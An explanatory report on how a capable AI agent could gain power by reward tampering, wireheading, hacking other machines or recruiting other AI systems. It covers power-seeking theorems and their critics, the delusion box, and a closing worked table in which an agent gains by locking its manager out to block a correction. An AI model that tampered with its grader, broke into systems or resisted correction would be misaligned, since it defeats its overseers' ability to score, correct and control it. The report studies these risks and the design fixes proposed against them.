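# How a capable AI could gain power by hacking its own reward, other machines and other AI systems

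## What do hacking, wireheading and power mean for an AI system?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, often over many steps, to achieve a result. Today's agents mostly run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. They write software, run commands on computers and can work for hours without human input. Some are also good at hacking, which means making a computer system do something its owners did not authorise. AI safety researchers worry that an agent with this skill might pursue a goal its makers did not intend, or pursue an intended goal by a method they would have forbidden. Such an agent might gain power by breaking into computers. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, even when others resist.

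Developers train AI agents by scoring what they do, and a computer calculates the score. An agent may therefore have a reason to hack the computer that scores it. That possibility connects computer security to wireheading, an idea with roots in the brain research of the 1950s.

### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and having the outcomes scored, without being shown the right action. The scores, called rewards, come from a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever the agent did before a high reward becomes more likely and whatever it did before a low one becomes less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times.

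Suppose a company uses an agent for customer support. Each customer's problem becomes a ticket in a database, and a scoring program gives the agent one point for every ticket whose status is "closed". At first the agent tries many different actions. Occasionally it sends a customer the right answer, closes the ticket and gets a point, and training makes that sequence slightly more likely. After enough rounds, the agent closes tickets reliably.

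Some actions pay off late. A question to a customer today earns nothing until the reply comes tomorrow, so training has to credit actions with rewards that arrive well after them. The standard way is to add up all future rewards, counting the later ones for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. If γ is 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about a third of a point today. If γ is 0.99, it is worth about nine tenths. A reward of one point per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, or 10 points in the first case and 100 in the second. An agent with a discount factor near 1 is far-sighted. It will accept a long period without reward in exchange for more reward afterwards, and a break-in can involve such a period.

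Training of this kind determines which behaviour grows stronger, but not what the agent ends up aiming at. One support agent might close tickets because it has something like a habit of solving customers' problems. Another might work out what the scoring program is likely to count for each ticket, and do that. Only the second agent is reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions according to what it believes its grader rewards. The two can earn identical scores as long as the program's scoring matches the manager's view of good work.

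### The grader runs on a computer too

In the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, an agent acts on its environment, and the environment returns observations and rewards. The model assumes that the agent cannot change the rules for the rewards at will. On a real computer, that assumption is only as reliable as the computer's security.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes the parts of this reward process. The process typically includes a program that turns information about the world into a number and a mechanism that collects the information. It may also let the user update the program. According to the paper, the program usually runs on a nearby computer. In the support office, these parts are the scoring program, the ticket database and the manager's settings page. The office also has a file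 where the points accumulate and software that runs the agent, with its weights and memory. All of this sits on ordinary machines, which have bugs and badly set permissions. An agent that can find such flaws in somebody else's server can in principle find them here too.

Some versions of Super Mario, for example, contain a bug that lets a player run new code from inside the game just by making certain moves. An agent that played for points might be able to use the bug to set the score. The score is part of the same program as the game, and the agent's ordinary moves are enough to reach it.

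Graders also score agents in tests that involve no training, and OpenAI's agents tried to fool a grader of this kind in July 2026. A test score is not strictly a reward, because the agent's weights don't change afterwards, but an agent that has learned to chase scores may still treat the two alike.

### Four ways to earn points

Suppose a hundred customer tickets are waiting and an agent can resolve forty of them in a day. If it does the work honestly, it earns forty points and forty customers get what they asked for.

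Now the agent notices that the scoring program checks only the status field. It sends all hundred customers the same polite form letter, closes every ticket and earns a hundred points. This is reward gaming, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend while leaving the grader intact. It is not hacking, because the scoring program still runs as written, and the mistake is in what its author told it to check. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a well-known real case in which an AI learned to play a boat-racing game with rewards at checkpoints along the course. The AI never finished the race because circling the checkpoints scored better.

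In reward tampering, the agent goes further and changes the process that produces the reward, whether that is the grader, its inputs or the record of the score. The support agent might corrupt the inputs by filling the database with a thousand invented tickets, all closed. It might rewrite the scoring program so that each ticket counts ten times, or edit the file that holds the total. Anthropic compares this to a person who hacks into an employer's payroll system to add a zero to their salary.

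Reward tampering usually requires some hacking, but not when the grader is a person. An agent scored by customer ratings could flatter or frighten customers into giving five stars without making any computer do something its owner had not authorised. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotional state to collect more "likes". If the algorithms do this and their intended task is to serve useful content, the researchers would count it as reward tampering.

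Wireheading is the extreme case of reward tampering. The agent sets its own reward, for example by writing the largest number the score file can hold, so it no longer needs to do the task, and anything it does afterwards is for some other reason. By contrast, an agent that has only made each closed ticket count ten times has a stronger reason than before to close tickets.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Many use "reward hacking" for what this report calls reward gaming, although gaming involves no break-in, and some use it for tampering as well. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) defines wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process and counts it as a subset of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* defines wireheading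 more narrowly, as direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. Under that definition, an agent that changes the reward function is not wireheading.

The distinction between gaming and tampering matters because, as Africa and Ting explain, the two have different remedies. The company can fix gaming by writing a better rule, such as one that gives reward only when the customer confirms that the problem is gone. A better rule won't stop an agent that can rewrite it, so to prevent tampering the company needs a system in which the agent has no control over its reward signal.

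### Where the word comes from

In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University passed small electric currents into rats' brains through implanted wires. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered about an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had felt the last one. In later tests in a box with a lever, rats learned to press the lever when the only reward was a pulse of current. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the effect. In later work, Olds found rats that would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever and press it until they were exhausted.

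Retellings tend to add that the rats died. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, says some of them kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. According to The Next Web (2021), no rats died in the original experiments, and the evidence that the habit could be deadly came from later ones.

The idea came from the experiments, but Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in a 1969 science fiction novella, for a person addicted to electric current from a wire in the brain. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length treatment of how to design a benevolent AI, listed wireheading among the ways such a design could fail. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk to AI researchers, Omohundro (2009) described a similar problem in a chess-playing robot. The robot has a register, a small piece of memory that holds the number of games it has won.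 If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Omohundro thought the problem depended on how the designers had worded the goal, and that a goal about games in the real world would avoid it.

A program had done something similar decades earlier. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) retells the case of Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule that emerged did nothing but look for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them. Its rating rose sharply, although it had discovered nothing. In the terms above, this was tampering with the record of the score, even though Eurisko had no concept of a score.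 Lenat fixed the problem by moving the reward code out of the part that Eurisko could modify.

### Three routes by way of a computer

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. Everitt and colleagues call an event an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it increases the agent's observed reward. The support agent has no use for an administrator's password in itself, but getting the password can become an instrumental goal if it lets the agent close more tickets. The argument that access, money and computing power would help with almost any goal is called instrumental convergence.

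Hacking could serve an agent's goals by three routes, which differ in what the agent breaks into or makes use of.

In one kind of hacking, the agent tampers with the scoring program, its inputs or the score file to get more reward. It isn't obvious how this could give the agent power, since a rat pressing a lever for reward has no influence over anybody. Reward hacking can lead to power only if the agent also has to keep control of the score against people who want to correct it.

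An AI could also hack other machines, such as a company's mail server, a supplier's database or a rented data centre. These hold things that are useful for many purposes, including passwords, money, private information and the computing power to run more copies of the AI. Hacking them is more directly linked to power than hacking its own reward is. But the owners can notice the intrusion, change the passwords and switch the machines off, so having access does not yet mean the AI can get its way when people resist.

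The third route is to use other AI systems, and it matters most for an agent that lacks the skill to break in anywhere. The support agent may write excellent letters but know nothing about server security. It could recruit existing AI systems to help, such as the coding agent that the company's engineers use. It could also build new agents from available models, or train a model, changing its weights to give it a new skill. Each option takes more resources than the one before, and any of them might supply what the agent needs for the other two routes.

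### Motive, ability and opportunity

Whether an agent will take any of these routes depends on three separate things: whether it would try (motive), what it could do if it tried (ability), and whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place (opportunity). The evaluation organisation METR used this scheme, with "means" for ability, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running inside their own companies.

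Evidence of an AI system's ability, motive or opportunity is often mistaken for evidence of one of the other two. When testers tell an agent to attack a practice network and it succeeds, they have measured its ability. Their instruction took the place of a motive, and if nobody was defending the network, they also supplied the opportunity. When researchers leave an agent's scoring code open in its working folder to see whether it edits the code, they learn something about its motive in that setting but almost nothing about its ability, because changing an open file takes no hacking skill. If a test machine accidentally has a live internet connection, that may mainly show that somebody misconfigured it.

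A proof that tampering brings in more reward shows that a reward-maximising agent has a motive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as one that maximises reward, but a language model trained with reinforcement learning may or may not fit that definition. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes in a footnote that the reward function is not necessarily the goal of the system that training produces. The proof therefore applies to a real model only to the extent that the model seeks reward, which has to be tested by experiment.

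METR applied all three tests to what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. The agents lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down, but METR expected that gap to narrow substantially within months.

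## Why would hacking help with almost any goal?

If the instrumental convergence argument is right, an agent can have a reason to break into computers even if nobody gave it that goal. Researchers have proved versions of the argument for simplified agents. Critics mostly accept that access, money and computing power are useful, but they doubt that a trained agent would seek them, and they doubt even more that it would do so on a scale that endangers humanity.

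### From a harmless goal to a break-in

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. Without special precautions, Omohundro wrote, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for people's safety. It would do these things to win more games, not out of malice. A robot that is off can't play, a copy can carry on if the original stops, and more computing power makes for better chess. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". He expected most systems to protect their goals as well, because a robot reprogrammed to play draughts will win fewer games of chess.

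The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and combined it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, people can't assume that a very capable AI will want anything they would recognise as sensible. They can still predict some of what it will do to reach its goal, because it will probably want to survive, keep its goals, become more intelligent, develop technology and acquire resources. In Bostrom's view, even a machine that cared only about calculating digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats.

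The book also lists hacking among six "superpowers", tasks that would give an AI a strategic advantage if it were far better at them than humans are. The other five are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, technological research and economically productive work. An AI that excelled at hacking could take over computing power across the internet, steal money and information, and escape from a computer its makers had confined it to.

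Breaking into computers can therefore help an AI get each of the things Bostrom expected it to want. A copy of the AI on somebody else's server survives if the owner switches off the original. An agent that controls the machine running its training can prevent changes to its goals. Extra processors let it think for longer, stolen designs save it years of research, and stolen money buys most other things. It is less clear whether an agent that had already set its own reward would still want any of this.

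The security technologist Bruce Schneier defines "hacking" more widely, as "a clever, unintended exploitation of a system" that subverts the system's rules at the expense of some other part of it (Urgent Communications, *Why AIs will become hackers*). One of his examples is the ice hockey player who first used a curved stick, which made it easier to lift the puck. Tax codes, financial markets and laws are also systems of rules, and even the best have gaps. Schneier (2021), in *When AIs Start Hacking*, predicted that AI would find vulnerabilities in social, economic and political systems and exploit them with unprecedented speed and scale.

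Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its tax bill, and the agent finds a gap in the law that no accountant had noticed. The agent has hacked the tax code in Schneier's sense. His report *The Coming AI Hackers* treats such cases as a generalisation of specification gaming, also called reward gaming. Because rules determine who owns things and who may give orders, an agent that exploited gaps in them could gain money or influence without an intrusion for a security team to detect.

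### Counting the futures that a choice leaves open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments into a theorem. The paper models an agent that moves through a finite number of states, collects a reward in each one as specified by a reward function, and always acts to get the largest possible discounted total.

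Power, in their definition, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they take many possible reward functions, work out the best total the agent could get from that state under each, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s, γ) is the best total from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front keeps the result finite, since the total tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

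Suppose an agent is in front of two doors. The left door leads to a room with one exit, and the right door leads to a room with three. Each exit leads to a different final outcome, where the agent stays forever and collects a fixed reward at every step. The four rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and nothing else earns a reward. In the left room the agent has to take the only outcome, which is worth 1/2 on average, so the room's power is 1/2. In the right room it can pick the best of three, which is worth 3/4 on average, so the room's power is 3/4.

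If an agent's goals are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it prefers. Three of them are behind the right door, so the agent goes right three times in four. With 99 outcomes on the right and one on the left, it would go right 99 times in a hundred.

The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be independent or evenly spread. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the largest reward is on the right. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements in this way for every reward function. Whenever a reward function favours the left door, swapping the left outcome's reward with that of a particular outcome on the right produces one that favours the right door. The left door is therefore never favoured in more than half of the rearrangements. Under certain conditions, they prove the same for any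 choice in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

Shutdown resembles the left door, because in many models an agent that is off stays in one state forever. The researchers show that for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown is better under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns of states. Avoiding immediate death is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

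The theorem isn't about computers, but getting the password to a second machine can be thought of as adding exits to the room. This works only if getting the password doesn't close other exits, as it might if the owners respond to the break-in by shutting the agent down. The model also covers only optimal agents that can see the whole state of their world, and even superhuman trained agents are rarely optimal. The researchers give one example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

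### When a break-in is worth the risk

Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of being a billionaire, which would help with many projects, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. In another example, an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would make the milk late.

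Whether hacking pays depends on the odds and the stakes. Suppose honest work is worth 10 to an agent, a successful hack 15, and a hack that its owners catch 0. If the chance of success is p, hacking is worth 15p on average, which exceeds 10 only if p is above two thirds. In general, with H for honest work, S for success and F for failure, and S greater than F, hacking pays if

p > (H − F)/(S − F)

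These invented figures show how the threshold moves:

| Situation | Honest work | Successful hack | Failed hack | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 15 | 0 | above 67% |
| Failure brings a heavy penalty | 10 | 15 | −30 | above 89% |
| Success brings far more control | 10 | 100 | 0 | above 10% |
| The agent counts any attack on the owner as a loss of 6 | 10 | 9 | −6 | hacking never pays |

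If the gain from a successful hack is large enough, an agent can have reason to try it even when it will probably fail. Good security lowers the chance of success and hacking skill raises it, so the same agent might behave well on one network and attack another. An agent that cares enough about the harm would rather work honestly, even if the hack were sure to succeed.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a related result that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved in 2015. Their agent allocates resources among regions of the universe. If it doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever this helps it elsewhere, unless it has an even better way to take resources from there. If it does care, it will still do so when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad finds this plausible but hardly new,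 and gives the example of people who care little for the welfare of coffee beans and grind them every morning. The result also shows that caring a little is not always enough, so an agent with mild concern for a server's owner might still rob the owner for a big enough gain.

Whether hacking is worthwhile also depends on how much the agent values future reward. Suppose honest work earns one point per step forever. A break-in earns nothing for ten steps, then permanently doubles the agent's points per step if it succeeds or reduces them to zero if it fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest work is worth 100 points and a successful break-in about 181, so the agent needs about a 55% chance of success for hacking to be worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest work is worth 10 points and a successful break-in only about 7, so the agent wouldn't hack even if success were certain.

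### Would a trained agent behave like a random one?

The two-door example treats an agent's goals as random draws. Gallow accepted that assumption for the sake of argument and still found much less convergence than Bostrom had. In a one-off decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either of two actions. Gallow did find that agents tend towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second of these biases in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

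The two-door example shows a bias towards further choices, which isn't the same as a bias towards survival or resources. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives. Other things being equal, an AI with random desires will probably play roulette, because most of the possible plans begin with it.

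Hacking may open up further choices, but it also leaves a lot to chance, so two of the biases conflict. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger when asked about a conflict of this kind in a forum discussion. The even odds between two actions can also be misleading if each action is a complete plan. Thousands of plans might share a first step, such as getting access to a better computer. A random agent could then be likely to take that step even though no single plan was especially likely.

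Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes and probabilities. If one situation offers every option that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra options widen the agent's range in every direction, as money or computing power roughly does, the agent will almost certainly choose that situation, and will accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach it.

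However, most real choices open some options and close others, and there may then be no general answer to which choice gives more power. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at one sixth. An agent that dislikes just one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the veto, which guarantees a good result. An agent that wants just one outcome should take the boost, because a half is better than a third. A break-in is often a choice of this sort, since the agent gains a machine but may lose its owners' trust.

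Tarsney expects the argument to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. Such a chance would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt would require a great sacrifice. The argument is less useful for prediction in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

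In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that developers don't draw an AI's goals at random. A person who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime, but nobody concludes that the person is likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that the same is true of an AI that can learn values to some extent and has a reasonable, if imperfect, training environment.

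Counting states also gives different answers depending on how someone defines the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. Likewise, if someone split the left door's outcome into five with independent values, the best of the eight outcomes would be on the left five times in eight. A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that the five were nearly identical and value them alike, but then the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent would do.

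Even an agent that sought power might stop far short of catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. The claim that they would pursue it until they permanently disempowered humanity is much stronger. Thorstad, for example, could use money for many things but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors. They consider the exact strength of convergence arguments an open question.

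Turner and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different rewards would train different internal goals, so most reward settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, without claiming that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

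Training can make an agent value a means for its own sake. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a language model with broad knowledge is unlikely to make this kind of mistake. To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when somebody described it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do hours into a task, when a small intrusion would help it finish.

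Thorstad's criticism is strongest against the prediction of catastrophe. The smaller claim, that some agents will sometimes hack because it helps, doesn't require that they want to rule anything. An agent that breaks into one server to finish one job has sought a little power for a short time. Random goals are a poor model of how an agent comes to do this. If a grader checks only the result and a break-in produces that result, training will make the agent more likely to break in, whatever the designers intended.

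## When does an agent gain by tampering with its own reward?

An agent that breaks into its own grader can collect reward directly, whereas breaking into somebody else's server gets it resources it still has to turn into reward. Theorists have worked out when an agent that maximises reward would tamper with its grader, and which design changes remove the motive.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It also stands outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the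 screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. A real agent runs on a machine inside the world, and Ring and Orseau asked what would change if the agent could alter its own inputs.

They imagined a device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent can send the box a program, and the box uses it to alter whatever the world sends back before the agent receives it. A customer-support agent with such a box could turn every report of its score into a perfect one. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would use the box:

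| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Yes, to set its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Quick arrival at observations that count as success | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the world | Not consistently, because the box hides what it wants to learn |

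The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent gives the box a probability p, and it expects an average reward of r if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Trying the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

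p > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that earns no reward honestly will use the box once it is more than 50% sure of it. One that earns 0.7 a step needs to be about 77% sure, and one that earns 0.95 needs to be about 95% sure. The more an agent earns honestly, the surer it must be before it uses the box, but it keeps some motive to do so unless it already earns the maximum.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world to get what they want, so they can no longer see their real surroundings. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to change the part of its input that carries the reward. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and see its surroundings.

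That difference matters when something can threaten the agent. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can overwrite. In a simplified case, the code can only change into a program that repeats the same action forever and earns no reward. The box already gives the best reinforcement-learning agent the maximum reward, and only a change to its code could lower that reward, so the agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to keep its own code intact. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later analysed an advanced agent that intervenes in how its own reward is provided. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes their work as a limiting case.

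### Following the arrows

The delusion box makes tampering effortless and immediate. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to study why an agent would tamper in a more ordinary setting. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

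To find a possible instrumental goal, a reader follows the solid arrows from a decision to a reward. The support office has at least two such paths:

- the agent's action → the customer's ticket → reward
- the agent's action → the scoring program → reward

The manager wants the agent to earn its reward by the first path. The second path also exists if the agent has permission to edit the scoring program or can get it by hacking. Without that path, changing the program can't be an instrumental goal, however clever the agent is. But the path's existence doesn't prove that the agent has this goal, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. For example, if the program already gave the maximum reward whatever happened, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. The researchers therefore conclude only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to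 tamper.

An agent can tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information into a number, or with the information that function receives. In a small grid world that illustrates both, the designers want an agent to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area.

In the first version, two squares on the grid hold the settings that determine how much each rock and each diamond is worth. Stepping on one switches its setting between −1 and +1. The designers have mistakenly chosen initial settings that reward rocks instead of diamonds. Visiting the user's square corrects this. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and collect both rocks and diamonds.

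In the second version, the reward function counts diamonds correctly, but its only input is the agent's view, which covers four squares. By visiting a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to that view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera. The agent's best plan is to cover the view with fake diamonds and go to the goal area. The researchers also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have reached its destination, and stops driving.

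The delusion box is the same kind of tampering as the fake diamonds, since it leaves the reward function alone. This kind of tampering can hurt the agent if it shares its inputs with the grader. A support agent that fills its only database with invented tickets may lose track of the real ones. If the grader has its own copy of the database, the agent can corrupt that copy and keep working from accurate records, so it has more reason to tamper.

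### How much delay is worth accepting

Tampering usually takes time, and an agent that spends its time on a break-in isn't closing tickets. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 points a step. Tampering earns nothing for five steps and then 1 point a step forever. With a discount factor γ, the two plans are worth

honest work: 0.7/(1 − γ)

tampering: γ⁵/(1 − γ)

The factor γ⁵ appears because the first tampered point arrives after five empty steps. Both totals have the same denominator, so tampering is better when γ⁵ is greater than 0.7, or when γ is above about 0.93.

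| Discount factor | Honest work | Tampering | Better plan | Longest delay that would still pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 5.9 | Honest work | 3 steps |
| 0.95 | 14.0 | 15.5 | Tampering | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 70 | 95 | Tampering | 35 steps |

Giving more weight to later rewards is enough to change the agent's choice, as in the earlier example of a break-in with a delayed payoff. Developers who want agents to carry out long projects need agents that value distant results, but the same trait also makes a slow break-in more attractive.

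Security can still make tampering a bad bet. If a failed attempt means that the agent never earns anything again, then at a discount factor of 0.99 tampering is worth the risk only if its chance of success is above about 74%. Raising the reward for honest work also helps. At 0.96 points a step, honest work would be worth 96 points, slightly more than tampering. However, this assumes that tampering yields no more than 1 point a step, and an agent that controls the score file might be able to write a much larger number. The 2025 paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that in the extreme case, where one action guarantees a higher reward than anything the agent could earn legitimately, the optimal agent takes that action.

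Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) tested this in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, using a program that approximates AIXI. Their agent moved around grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 squares, looking for a dispenser that sometimes gave a reward. It could also step on a blue square, which in one variant fixed the reward at the largest whole number the software could safely handle, roughly 10¹⁶. In other variants, the square changed the reward function, the agent's observations, or the process that produced those observations.

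Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper. When the researchers let them plan far enough ahead, the agents tampered consistently, as the theory predicts. The paper gives no success rates, and the agent only had to walk onto a square that the researchers had built for tampering. The experiment therefore supports the claim about motive, but it doesn't show that such an agent could find or exploit a flaw in a real grader.

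### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent has a reason to rewrite its reward function only if it expects to benefit from the new one. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a way to remove that reason in 2007, while designing an agent that could rewrite any part of its own code. The agent should imagine the futures its actions might lead to and score them all with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. If Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time, the change looks like this for an agent choosing at time k:

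standard agent: maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

current-function agent: maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

R is the reward that a given function assigns to a given state. The two agents' objectives differ only in the subscript on Θ. A standard agent that plans to rewrite the scoring program counts the points the new program will award. A current-function agent predicts that the plan will leave an office full of unanswered customers and scores that outcome with the old program, which awards no points for it.

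*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) had already proved a related result for agents that can change their own goals. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its goal with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. The agent's next action depends on how it evaluates the future.

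A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the goal it will have at that step, so it makes the change. No plan can score more than 1 per step, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and changing its goal is worth exactly that. A "realistic" agent judges future steps by its present goal and predicts how a changed version of itself would act. It leaves its goal alone because a player that is satisfied with any move will win fewer games.

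An "ignorant" agent also uses its present goal, but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, however it modifies itself. It therefore sees no difference between a plan that includes a modification and the same plan without one. It has no motive to change its goal, but it may do so by accident or damage its own circuitry.

When the far-sighted support agent judges its options by today's program, honest work is worth 70. Tampering takes five steps away from work, and the extra points afterwards count for nothing. Tampering is therefore worth about 67 if the agent expects to return to its customers as before, and 0 if it expects to stop working once it has the points. Both values are below 70, so the agent stays honest without any penalty for tampering or any improvement in security.

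The rule is harder to apply than to state. The 2019 paper *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* calls it elegant but notes that it is easiest to implement when the agent knows the reward function. The agent also has to simulate the outcome of each plan. A scoring program can evaluate thousands of simulated offices, but a manager who rates the agent's work can't.

### A reason to resist correction

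The current-function rule leaves open how the agent should predict its own later behaviour. If the manager changes the scoring program tomorrow, the agent will follow the new program from then on. When planning today, the agent can take this into account or ignore it.

Suppose the scoring program counts closed tickets, and the agent earns 0.7 points a step by sending form letters. The manager notices and prepares a correction, so that only solved problems will count. Solving problems takes longer and closes fewer tickets, so by the old count the agent's future work would earn only 0.4 a step. The agent could prevent the correction by spending one step locking the manager out of the settings page. With a discount factor of 0.99, and every future scored by the old program, the choice looks like this:

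| How the agent predicts its later behaviour | Accept the correction | Block the correction | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plans for the change | 40 | 69 | Blocks it |
| It ignores the change | 70 | 69 | Accepts it |

The agent that plans for the change correctly predicts that its corrected self will stop sending form letters. Under today's program, that would lose it 30 points, so it is worth giving up one step of work to prevent the correction. The other agent wrongly expects to keep sending form letters, so it sees no reason to use a step on the settings page and accepts the correction.

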